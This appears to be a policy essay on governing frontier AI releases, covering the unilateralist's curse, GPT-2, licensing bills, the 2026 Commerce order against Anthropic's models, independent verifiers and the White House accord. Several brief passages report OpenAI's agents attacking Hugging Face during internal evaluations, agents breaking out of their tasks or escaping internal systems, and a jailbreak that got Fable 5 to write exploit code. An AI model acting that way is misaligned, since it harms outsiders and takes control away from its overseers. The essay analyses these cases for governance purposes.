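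Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that individual initiative may have helped in the past because societies were too deferential. Both replies are reasonable but hard to test. The size of the worst mistake seems more important. If a bad economic project costs its backers $1 million, letting many people try their ideas may pay off even when most fail. That approach is much harder to justify for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

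### Competing and foreign developers

A company can adopt a strict voting rule for its own releases without making the industry much safer. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. Four require five independent approvals, so each has a 0.001% chance of wrongly releasing its model. At the fifth, the chief executive decides alone and is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that at least one model is released is still about 10%, almost all of it due to the fifth developer.

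A national veto has the same weakness. If the United States blocks a model and a developer elsewhere releases an equivalent one, American hospitals may face the same attacks. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws can simply move the curse to states, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. An international licence could replace these separate decisions with a joint one, but only for developers whose governments enforced it.

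One developer's decision to release a model constrains the other developers most when the release includes the weights. If four of five developers veto a release but the fifth publishes its weights, the four can no longer keep the capability from the public.

### GPT-2 and the restraint of others

OpenAI met this problem in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It planned to release larger versions in stages so that researchers could study the effects of each. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on interviews with AI researchers, describes how this plan depended on people whom OpenAI didn't control.

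Many of these developers cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 trained similar models and followed OpenAI's release schedule, although AI21 thought OpenAI had overestimated the danger. The chip-maker NVIDIA published the code for a larger model but kept the weights private. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model specialised in fake news, and initially gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it by email. Grover's lead author disagreed with OpenAI's approach because he thought researchers needed full access to the models to develop defences.

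The plan nearly failed in June, when Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Google had given him the computing power, worth about $43,000, for free. OpenAI's staff explained the possible misuses to him, but he still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then argued that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but that developers would need a habit of caution when more powerful models arrived. This persuaded Leahy to keep his model private. The model later turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

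In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a model roughly as capable as the largest GPT-2. They too had used free computing power from Google, which Shevlane thinks wanted to promote its own chips over NVIDIA's. One of the students believed someone could do the same for under $10,000. Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September, and the Grover team released its largest version, citing the similar models already available. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, partly for the same reason.

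Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success. A malicious user would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest version. At least four groups held back comparable models until OpenAI released its own, but this could not make up for the three groups that published. If ten groups can reproduce a model and each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is 35%.

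The case differs from the simple model of the curse because the groups influenced one another and Google had a commercial reason to help people reproduce GPT-2. It is also unclear whether publication was a mistake. In November, OpenAI reported that the machine-written disinformation it had feared had not yet appeared on public platforms. GPT-2 is therefore good evidence that a few groups can end a voluntary delay, but not that ending it did much harm.

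### Open weights in 2026

Seven years later, a developer still cannot prevent others from publishing a similar model. As of December 2026, the main American and European rules for frontier models did not require developers to get permission before publishing weights, and China's filing rules might not apply to a developer that posted weights only for users abroad.

Several developers and researchers have written voluntary rules, including the 2026 framework that Z.AI helped to prepare, but these rules do not bind competitors that reject them. *Beyond the Binary* described this gap in July 2025, when one company could publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous for open release. Licence terms also give little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

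A closed developer's veto can still delay the spread of a new ability. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the 2024 range still held, open-weight models would match it between September 2026 and February 2028. The estimate is old for a fast-moving field, and Epoch expected the gap to shrink.

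The number of groups able to end such a delay is also likely to grow. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model of a given ability could fall about a thousandfold in five years. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost $100,000, which many universities and criminal groups could afford. Small models could also escape rules such as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is based on training compute. Cheaper training would increase N, the number of groups in the formula for the curse, so a harmful release would become more likely even if each group remained equally careful.

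The value of a temporary veto depends on how people use the delay. Suppose a public authority blocks the release of Ferret's weights, and a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model six months later. If nobody has repaired the software flaw by then, the veto has only postponed the attacks. But if the software's maintainers start work at once, 150 of the 200 hospitals in the earlier example can install the repair within days, and the other 50 can install it after the five months their equipment supplier needs. All 200 would be protected against that flaw about a month before the foreign model appeared.

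## Should one public authority license releases?

A licence would make release depend on a public authority's permission. If Ferret, the hypothetical hacking model, needed one, it could pass every test its developer had set, and the developer would still have to wait for an official to approve its release. The United States has no licensing statute for AI models. In June 2026, however, its government in effect controlled who could use the newest models of two leading developers, and a bill now in Congress would require a review before release.

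### What a licence would add

Hospitals that never bought Ferret might sue after an attack, but compensation wouldn't undo a cancelled operation. A licensing authority could refuse or delay Ferret's release on their behalf before any attack.

A public authority could also use information that nobody can give the developer. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman behind the main licensing bill, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a foreign spy service has broken into the company that supplies scanners to 50 hospitals. Ferret would then be much more dangerous to those hospitals than its developer realised, but the agency might expose its source if it told the developer why.

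A common rule would also ease the competitive pressure to release early. Suppose Ferret's developer loses $30 million in sales for every month it waits while a rival sells a similar model. The developer then has a strong reason to keep the defenders' head start short, even if both companies would prefer that everyone waited four months. If the same licensing rule binds both companies, neither loses customers to the other by waiting.

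Finally, a licence would bind a developer that ignores advice. In the earlier example of five developers, nearly all of the 10% chance of a wrongful release came from the fifth, whose chief executive decided alone. If an authority also had to approve each release, and independently made the same mistake 10% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%. But more safe models would be refused, because a safe model from the fifth developer would fail at least one of the two checks 19% of the time, up from 10% with the chief executive alone.

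### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had announced it on 18 September, and some reports, including New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, treated the announcement as its introduction.

Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical,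 biological or radiological weapons.

The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. If giving Ferret to software maintainers counted as a release, its developer would have to submit the model by 31 December 2026 to keep its planned date of 1 March even if the review were extended.

Developers could generally deploy a model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations, so a recommendation would work much like a licence condition. If the agency recommended identity checks and a sixteen-week head start, the developer would normally have to provide both. The NSA would then be choosing safeguards as well as judging risk. It knows a great deal about attacks, but probably much less about how long a hospital's equipment supplier needs to check a repair.

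If the government fails to finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway. This prevents endless delay, but it makes review before release depend on staffing. Suppose the NSA can review three models at once and each review takes 30 days. If developers submit eight models in the same week, the agency can finish six within 60 days, and the other two can be released without a review. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, an understaffed or hostile agency could block a model by doing nothing.

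The bill's review would largely miss some dangers. The NSA would examine what a model could help people do, so it might pay little attention to an agent's tendency to break out of its task. The review would also come before release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal evaluations. To prevent that kind of accident, Congress would have to regulate internal use as well.

Another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or slow models already in operation if the government considers them too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Officials could use this power against a danger that reviewers had missed, but they could not recall weights that had already been published.

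### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits by independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would oversee. The audits would happen twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

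| | American AI Security Act | Great American AI Act, June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | The NSA | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before release, and again after a substantial modification | Twice a year |
| Effect on a release | It generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer decides, subject to audits and incident reports |
| Main role of the Commerce Department | Writing the regulations | Overseeing the verifiers and running the federal testing centre |

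Audits on a fixed timetable could easily miss the point at which a company decides to release a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor who visited at the start of June and December would have seen the results of both decisions only in December. But auditors can examine how a company behaves between releases, which a 30-day test of one model can't show.

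The draft Great American AI Act would also establish the testing centre, now CAISSI, in statute and authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), "development" covers whatever a developer does before deployment. A state therefore probably could not create its own licence during that time, even though Congress would not have created a federal one. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

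### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It put Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and limited Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to two of its models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

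Secondary accounts disagree about some of these facts. Mondaq, for instance, dates Mythos 5 to April, probably confusing it with Mythos Preview, and says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates both releases to June and says the order took effect immediately.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the law is unsettled on whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) links the order to rules about foreign military-intelligence services, which name specific countries such as China and Russia. It finds some factual basis for the concern in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using those grounds to restrict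 all foreign persons worldwide. Some members of Congress understood the order's legal basis differently. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) refers to powers over emerging and foundational technologies.

Lutnick's letter did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic wrote the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

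Anthropic tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that they could all produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave a criminal almost nothing new. However, Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product, and the department's letter contained no evidence to compare with its findings. *Redeploying Fable 5*, which is Anthropic's own account, adds that CAISI, as the centre was then called, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

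On 26 June, the department let named organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

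Anthropic went further in its published commitments, promising designated officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often.

The order shows how quickly a government can stop a hosted model, since Anthropic had switched off both models by midnight. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The developer's servers are a chokepoint for a hosted model, but the department would have had no similar control over published weights.

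As a safety measure, though, the order was poorly targeted. For two weeks or more, it cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal gang could have kept its access to Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. Mondaq notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, so a similar order might now have that effect.

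### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT‑5.6 Sol but did not order it to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced a limited preview "at their request" for partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials had approved each of about 20 companies. That is a stronger form of control, because needing officials' approval for each company is close to a licence, while sending them a list only informs them.

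The government published no legal basis for the request, and OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol was below its Critical level for cyber-security, but that benchmarks could not capture every way of using the model. It gave this uncertainty and Sol's increased abilities as reasons for a phased release. It also objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that restrictions keep useful tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

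CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission to go ahead, and the public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

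A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). The June executive order on AI helps explain how officials could make both claims. It rules out licensing under its section on frontier models but leaves older powers, including export controls, in place.

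Fear of an order like the one that cost Anthropic its best products in one evening may have made OpenAI hesitant to refuse the administration's request, but it can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing the launch with officials since before that order.

### Faults that a better law could correct

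Neither company could look up the standard its model had to meet. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the government's unpublished framework covered. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

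A statute could require published criteria while keeping the test questions secret. After its dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that let Ferret do only what a free program already does would score low on the first measure. With such a scale, Anthropic and the department could have disagreed about the Amazon report in the same terms, but someone would still have had to decide what score justified a suspension.

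The law could also require written reasons and a quick appeal. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, while Legion, a customer with staff in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order. The government restored access within three weeks, so a ruling after six months would have done little for either company. A special judge with a security clearance might settle such disputes in days. If a refusal depended on classified intelligence, the developer still could not see all the evidence against its model.

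Involving more than one department might also help. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the order and that none was required. In such a review, cyber-security officials might have asked for a comparison with weaker models before the suspension rather than after it.

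Political pressure is harder to remove. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics of the request fear that the administration could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Supporters of closer ties think they might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since a president can increase a testing body's resources while restricting its freedom.

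Officials could also use a licence against a company they dislike. When the government issued the order, it was already in litigation with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how officials used its technology. The published accounts do not show that this dispute caused the order, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that officials had a wider concern about powerful models. But without published criteria, Anthropic could hardly show whether it had been treated unequally.

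Fixed terms for CAISSI's leaders, a budget set by Congress and a duty to publish results would make political interference harder. The Great American AI Act would supply the statutory basis and some of the money. The American AI Security Act would assign the reviews to the NSA, a military intelligence agency under the president's authority, so the bill would need other protections against political pressure.

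### Problems that any licence would have

Better drafting can reduce the influence of large developers but not eliminate it. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The risk is high in AI because those companies employ many of the available experts. OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington while CAISI tested their model. Anthropic has offered staff and computing power to the government, along with evaluations that officials can apply to other developers. The testers need such help, but an evaluation designed by Anthropic may miss a rival's particular weaknesses or penalise the rival for taking a different approach.

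A company could also misuse a report like Amazon's to have a competitor's product suspended. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also builds its own, but the published accounts do not point to a commercial motive. Amazon also helped to review the evidence and is working on the common scale.

Developers would influence release decisions even without a licensing system, and they have the most influence when they decide alone. An agency could limit their influence by publishing its meetings, paying for its own tests and using evaluations from several sources. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, so at least one large developer doesn't see a stronger tester as a threat. It is hard to tell whether this is because OpenAI wants competent officials or because it expects to cope with regulation better than smaller rivals.

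Licensing would burden small developers more, relative to their size. If preparing for a review cost $3 million, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.015% of it, and one with $30 million would spend 10%. The smaller company may also be less able to survive 60 days without sales from its new model. Requiring licenses only above a high capability threshold would exempt most small developers, and the government could pay to test the others' models.

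The authority couldn't safely exempt all small companies, because a copy of Ferret would be just as dangerous if ten people had built it. The Great American draft would require large frontier developers to report incidents, which keeps costs down but could leave a ten-person company with a dangerous model outside the rule. As training gets cheaper, a capability threshold will cover more small companies, and the authority will have more models to review with the same staff.

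In the United States, a licence must also respect the First Amendment's protection of speech. That protection probably covers the algorithms behind a model and the work people create with one, but perhaps not the weights. Courts apply a moderately demanding test to rules that ignore the content of speech and a much stricter one to rules aimed at particular content. Measuring whether Ferret could break into hospital systems would therefore be easier for an authority to defend in court than measuring its political opinions. Congress would probably also have to grant the licensing power clearly, since courts are wary of agencies that claim major new powers under old statutes.

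How courts would apply these principles to frontier models is uncertain. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, considers First Amendment questions the most important legal questions in AI and wants outsiders to find suitable test cases. If courts decided that distributing a model was protected expression, even a carefully designed licensing requirement for open weights could fail in court.

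A licence also gives the state more power over everyone else. The NSA would see each covered model, along with the developer's safety tests, before the public saw the model. As an intelligence agency, it might benefit from unrepaired software flaws. If Ferret could find a flaw that the NSA was using to spy on another country, the agency would have a reason to keep Ferret away from the software's maintainers.

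Officials could also deny the public a model that they kept using themselves. Congress could forbid the NSA to use a submitted model for anything except the review, and have a separate body audit its compliance. But a national licensing authority is poorly placed to refuse permission to its own government. Letting developers decide avoids that problem but leaves great power with a few executives, whom the people at risk can't vote out. The choice depends partly on how well courts and legislatures control the government.

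### What an international authority would add

Developers in other countries would not need an American licence to release their models at home. Suppose six countries each have a developer with an equally dangerous model, and each national authority independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If a world licensing body had to confirm each approval, and had an independent 10% error rate, the chance that at least one model passed both checks would be about 6%.

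*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a less centralised approach in which national authorities would regulate their own developers, including by requiring approval before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites, would monitor these national systems and help to harmonise them. A separate agreement would bar states without a certified system from importing advanced AI chips.

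The agency would thus check regulators, and national authorities would still decide on particular models. If certification cut each authority's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance of at least one wrongful approval among the six would fall from 47% to about 17%. A world licence would reduce that chance further, but governments may be more willing to accept inspection of their procedures than a foreign veto over their companies.

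The proposal relies heavily on controlling access to chips, which gives governments that want to train frontier models a strong reason to qualify for them. That incentive weakens if a country can make its own chips or if training a dangerous model comes to require far fewer of them.

Secrecy would also limit inspectors. They could check that a national authority had enough staff, followed its own rules and had refused some models. But they might not be able to check how good its hacking test was, since a government with a classified benchmark may refuse to show it to foreigners. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Taken literally, the June order against Anthropic also barred UK AISI's foreign staff, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

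Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. National authorities could start cooperating sooner by recognising one another's tests or agreeing to report refusals to each other. If Britain refused to license Ferret because it could disable hospital scanners, the American authority would at least know to test for that before making its own decision.

### A review board inside a single national project

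Belfield also discusses a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models with private companies. A government could instead run a national project with an internal review board. That would change the problem, because the state would both develop the models and approve their release.

An internal board could see more than an outside licensing authority usually does. With full access, it could read training records, examine the security around the weights and monitor a model's use from the first day. It might have connected the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May with the alert in June, if employees had been required to report both. Members with security clearances could also compare the tests with classified intelligence about likely attackers.

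The board would find it much harder to check its superiors. The project's director might want to use Ferret against a foreign power's hospitals, or a president might want to use it against domestic opponents. If the president could dismiss the board's members, they might be replaced after their first objection, and secrecy laws could stop them from telling the public why they had left.

The board might also miss the same technical faults as the project. When there are several developers, an unexpected result at one company can prompt the others to look for the same fault, as OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts. A single project has no other domestic developer to compare results with. The board could pay a separate team to build different tests, but that team would still depend on the project for access to the model and perhaps for its next contract.

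A legislature could appoint the members for fixed terms, give them their own budget and require the project to answer their objections in writing before any release. It could also let them report to a committee outside the government's control. In a joint project, allied governments could appoint some of the members, whom no single president could dismiss. But an ally with a veto might hold up a safe model to bargain over trade or military aid.

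## What can independent verifiers contribute?

A government could use independent verifiers to check Ferret, the hypothetical hacking model, rather than run every test itself. Independent verifiers test or audit a developer against set criteria but don't develop the model themselves. The government could state the safety result it requires, license several private verifiers to check whether developers achieve it, and let each developer choose one.

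Supporters of this mixed design hope that private bodies can hire experts whom a government office can't afford. Several verifiers may also use different tests, so a blind spot in one test would not affect every developer. But the design makes releases safer only if a verifier is willing to fail a paying client and somebody acts on the result.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their design, a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must hire one of these regulators, but they can compare prices and methods and switch later. The regulators write detailed requirements, monitor their clients and penalise violations. The government can withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve the required results.

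*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) quotes Hadfield and Clark's expectation that private regulators would also invent new methods, some using AI. Suppose the government sets a limit of 0.5 successful attacks on hospitals a year for each model. One regulator might require Ferret's developer to check customers' identities, while another might use an AI system to find accounts that seem to belong to the same gang. The government would not need to know in advance which method was better.

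The government would still need to know whether each regulator was succeeding, and one year's results would be weak evidence. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate, a model exactly at the limit of 0.5 expected attacks a year has a 39% chance of contributing to at least one in any given year (1 − e⁻⁰·⁵). A model twice as dangerous has a 63% chance, so its regulator would still see no attacks 37% of the time. Combining results from many models would help, but developers release only a few major ones a year. The government also can't wait for results when the danger is something like an engineered pandemic. It would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise the design was supposed to let it do without.

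### Ball's exchange of audits for legal protection

Ball names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his main inspirations, but he would make participation voluntary and reward developers for taking part. In his proposal, a legislature would first create a commission to license private bodies. Its members would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with appointees of Congress and the president. Applicants for a license would need technical and legal credibility and would have to show that they are independent of the industry.

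Each licensed body publishes its own safety and security standards, certifies developers that meet them, and audits those developers once a year. Ball expects the bodies to compete partly on cost, so developers would presumably pay them.

A certificate gives the developer a "safe harbor" from claims in tort, the part of civil law that covers wrongs such as negligence. If a customer misuses the model and harms somebody, the victim can't sue the developer in tort. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example of harm from a developer's own use is a model that escapes from an internal system and harms outsiders. OpenAI's agents did something close to this to Hugging Face more than a year later.

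A private body can end a client's protection if the client breaks the rules. The commission audits the private bodies and periodically renews their licences. It can revoke a body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations, and all of that body's clients then lose their protection at once.

Ball thinks the protection is justified in itself, not only as an incentive. A fraud victim can't sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball expects AI to become just as basic to the economy. Without reform, judges and juries with no particular expertise might write the first rules for frontier developers, one unusual case at a time. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

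Under this reform, however, the hospitals would bear the losses. If a gang used a certified Ferret to do $20 million of damage to a hospital, the hospital could sue the gang, which it would probably never find, but not the developer. Ball would consider limiting the protection to harms below some level, such as $500 million of property damage, but this hospital's loss would be too small for that to help. He also suggests a weaker version, a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. The hospital could then win by proving that the developer had been careless. Ball accepts that some developers might not join on those terms.

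Ball's proposal also lets the private bodies define much of the problem. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the required results, while Ball's commission would have no broad power to make rules. He suggests that lawmakers could set targets, such as a number of injuries or incidents of property damage, once they have more data. Until then, two equally dangerous models could face different standards, neither set by elected officials.

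Ball would certify whole companies because developers update their models too often for each version to be a useful unit of regulation. A certificate would therefore cover internal use and security as well as released models. However, a certificate issued last November would be of little help in judging whether Ferret was ready for release this April.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 was originally close to Ball's proposal, but legislators removed most of the legal protection over the next year and a half. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the bill's source.

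| Version of SB 813 | What it offered or created |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Civil immunity for harm from AI that a private body had certified, with the attorney general designating those bodies |
| May 2025 | A rebuttable presumption that the developer of certified AI had taken reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A state commission on AI standards and safety, and "independent verification organizations" |
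| September 2026, enacted | A voluntary scheme for such organisations under the state's Government Operations Agency |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the earliest of these versions, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the reduction to a presumption. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a further draft, which would have had the commission write minimum and advanced safety standards, as well as procedures for suspending an auditor's registration.

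Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with a companion law, AB 1405. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January and requires verification organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. It also provides for working groups in which interested parties can help identify safety standards.

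AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029, anyone in California must register with the state before selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". Auditors must describe their services, procedures and qualifications, and keep their reports for at least ten years. They can't audit their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. If Ferret's head of safety joined an auditing firm in January, the firm couldn't assign her to audit that safety work until the following January.

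Neither law requires developers to get an audit. Mondaq reports that under one of them, an audit can help reduce liability for harm, but this is a much weaker incentive than the immunity in the first draft. California has therefore regulated who may supply audits without creating much new demand for them. Illinois has done more to create demand, since its SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

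The definition of a covered audit also limits what California's register can achieve. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory's test of whether Ferret could disable hospital scanners might not count as one, because it would measure the model's abilities rather than the company's compliance.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that a separate Californian regime would further fragment AI rules, while OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

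### Checking compliance with SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, gives auditors something to check. It requires the developers it covers to publish their safety frameworks, report certain serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But each developer writes its own framework, so a company can comply with a weak one.

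*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and developers must in return disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. Singer and colleagues argue that this arrangement produces information for later policies while AI is changing too fast for anyone to write good permanent rules.

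For the bargain to work, California must decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports so the serious ones get attention. The Carnegie report also recommends strengthening the state's evaluation and assessment ecosystem and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The level of detail in a developer's promises matters most to a verifier. If Ferret promises in its framework to "monitor accounts as appropriate", a verifier can confirm only that some monitoring exists. If it promises to block an account within an hour of five suspicious requests, the verifier can send five and time the response. A detailed promise is riskier for the developer, which can be fined for breaking it, so officials may have to insist on the detail.

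### The White House accord and the Joint Commitment

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities are the same single-page document, though news reports sometimes refer to them as separate agreements. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives the full title, which joins the two names with a colon. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk signed for their companies.

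The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. They also promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems. The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while the House speaker, Mike Johnson, described it as a statement of principles.

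The auditor's task is worded narrowly. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Suppose Ferret's developer intends to block each account after five suspicious requests, and the system always does. The auditor could report complete success, even though a gang with 20 accounts would still have an 87% chance of getting a working attack. The accord doesn't clearly assign anyone outside the company to judge whether the control is good enough.

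The accord also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards themselves. Their technical knowledge could help them write good standards, but they would also be setting the standards they are judged by.

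The Cato Institute is a think tank that generally favours light regulation. Its article *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways. But another Cato article objects that no agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep such commitments, and that no threshold marks a failure. It also questions how voluntary the commitments are. Emil Michael, vice chair of the federal task force on super intelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". A company might therefore keep its promises out of fear of the government, without knowing what would count as breaking them.

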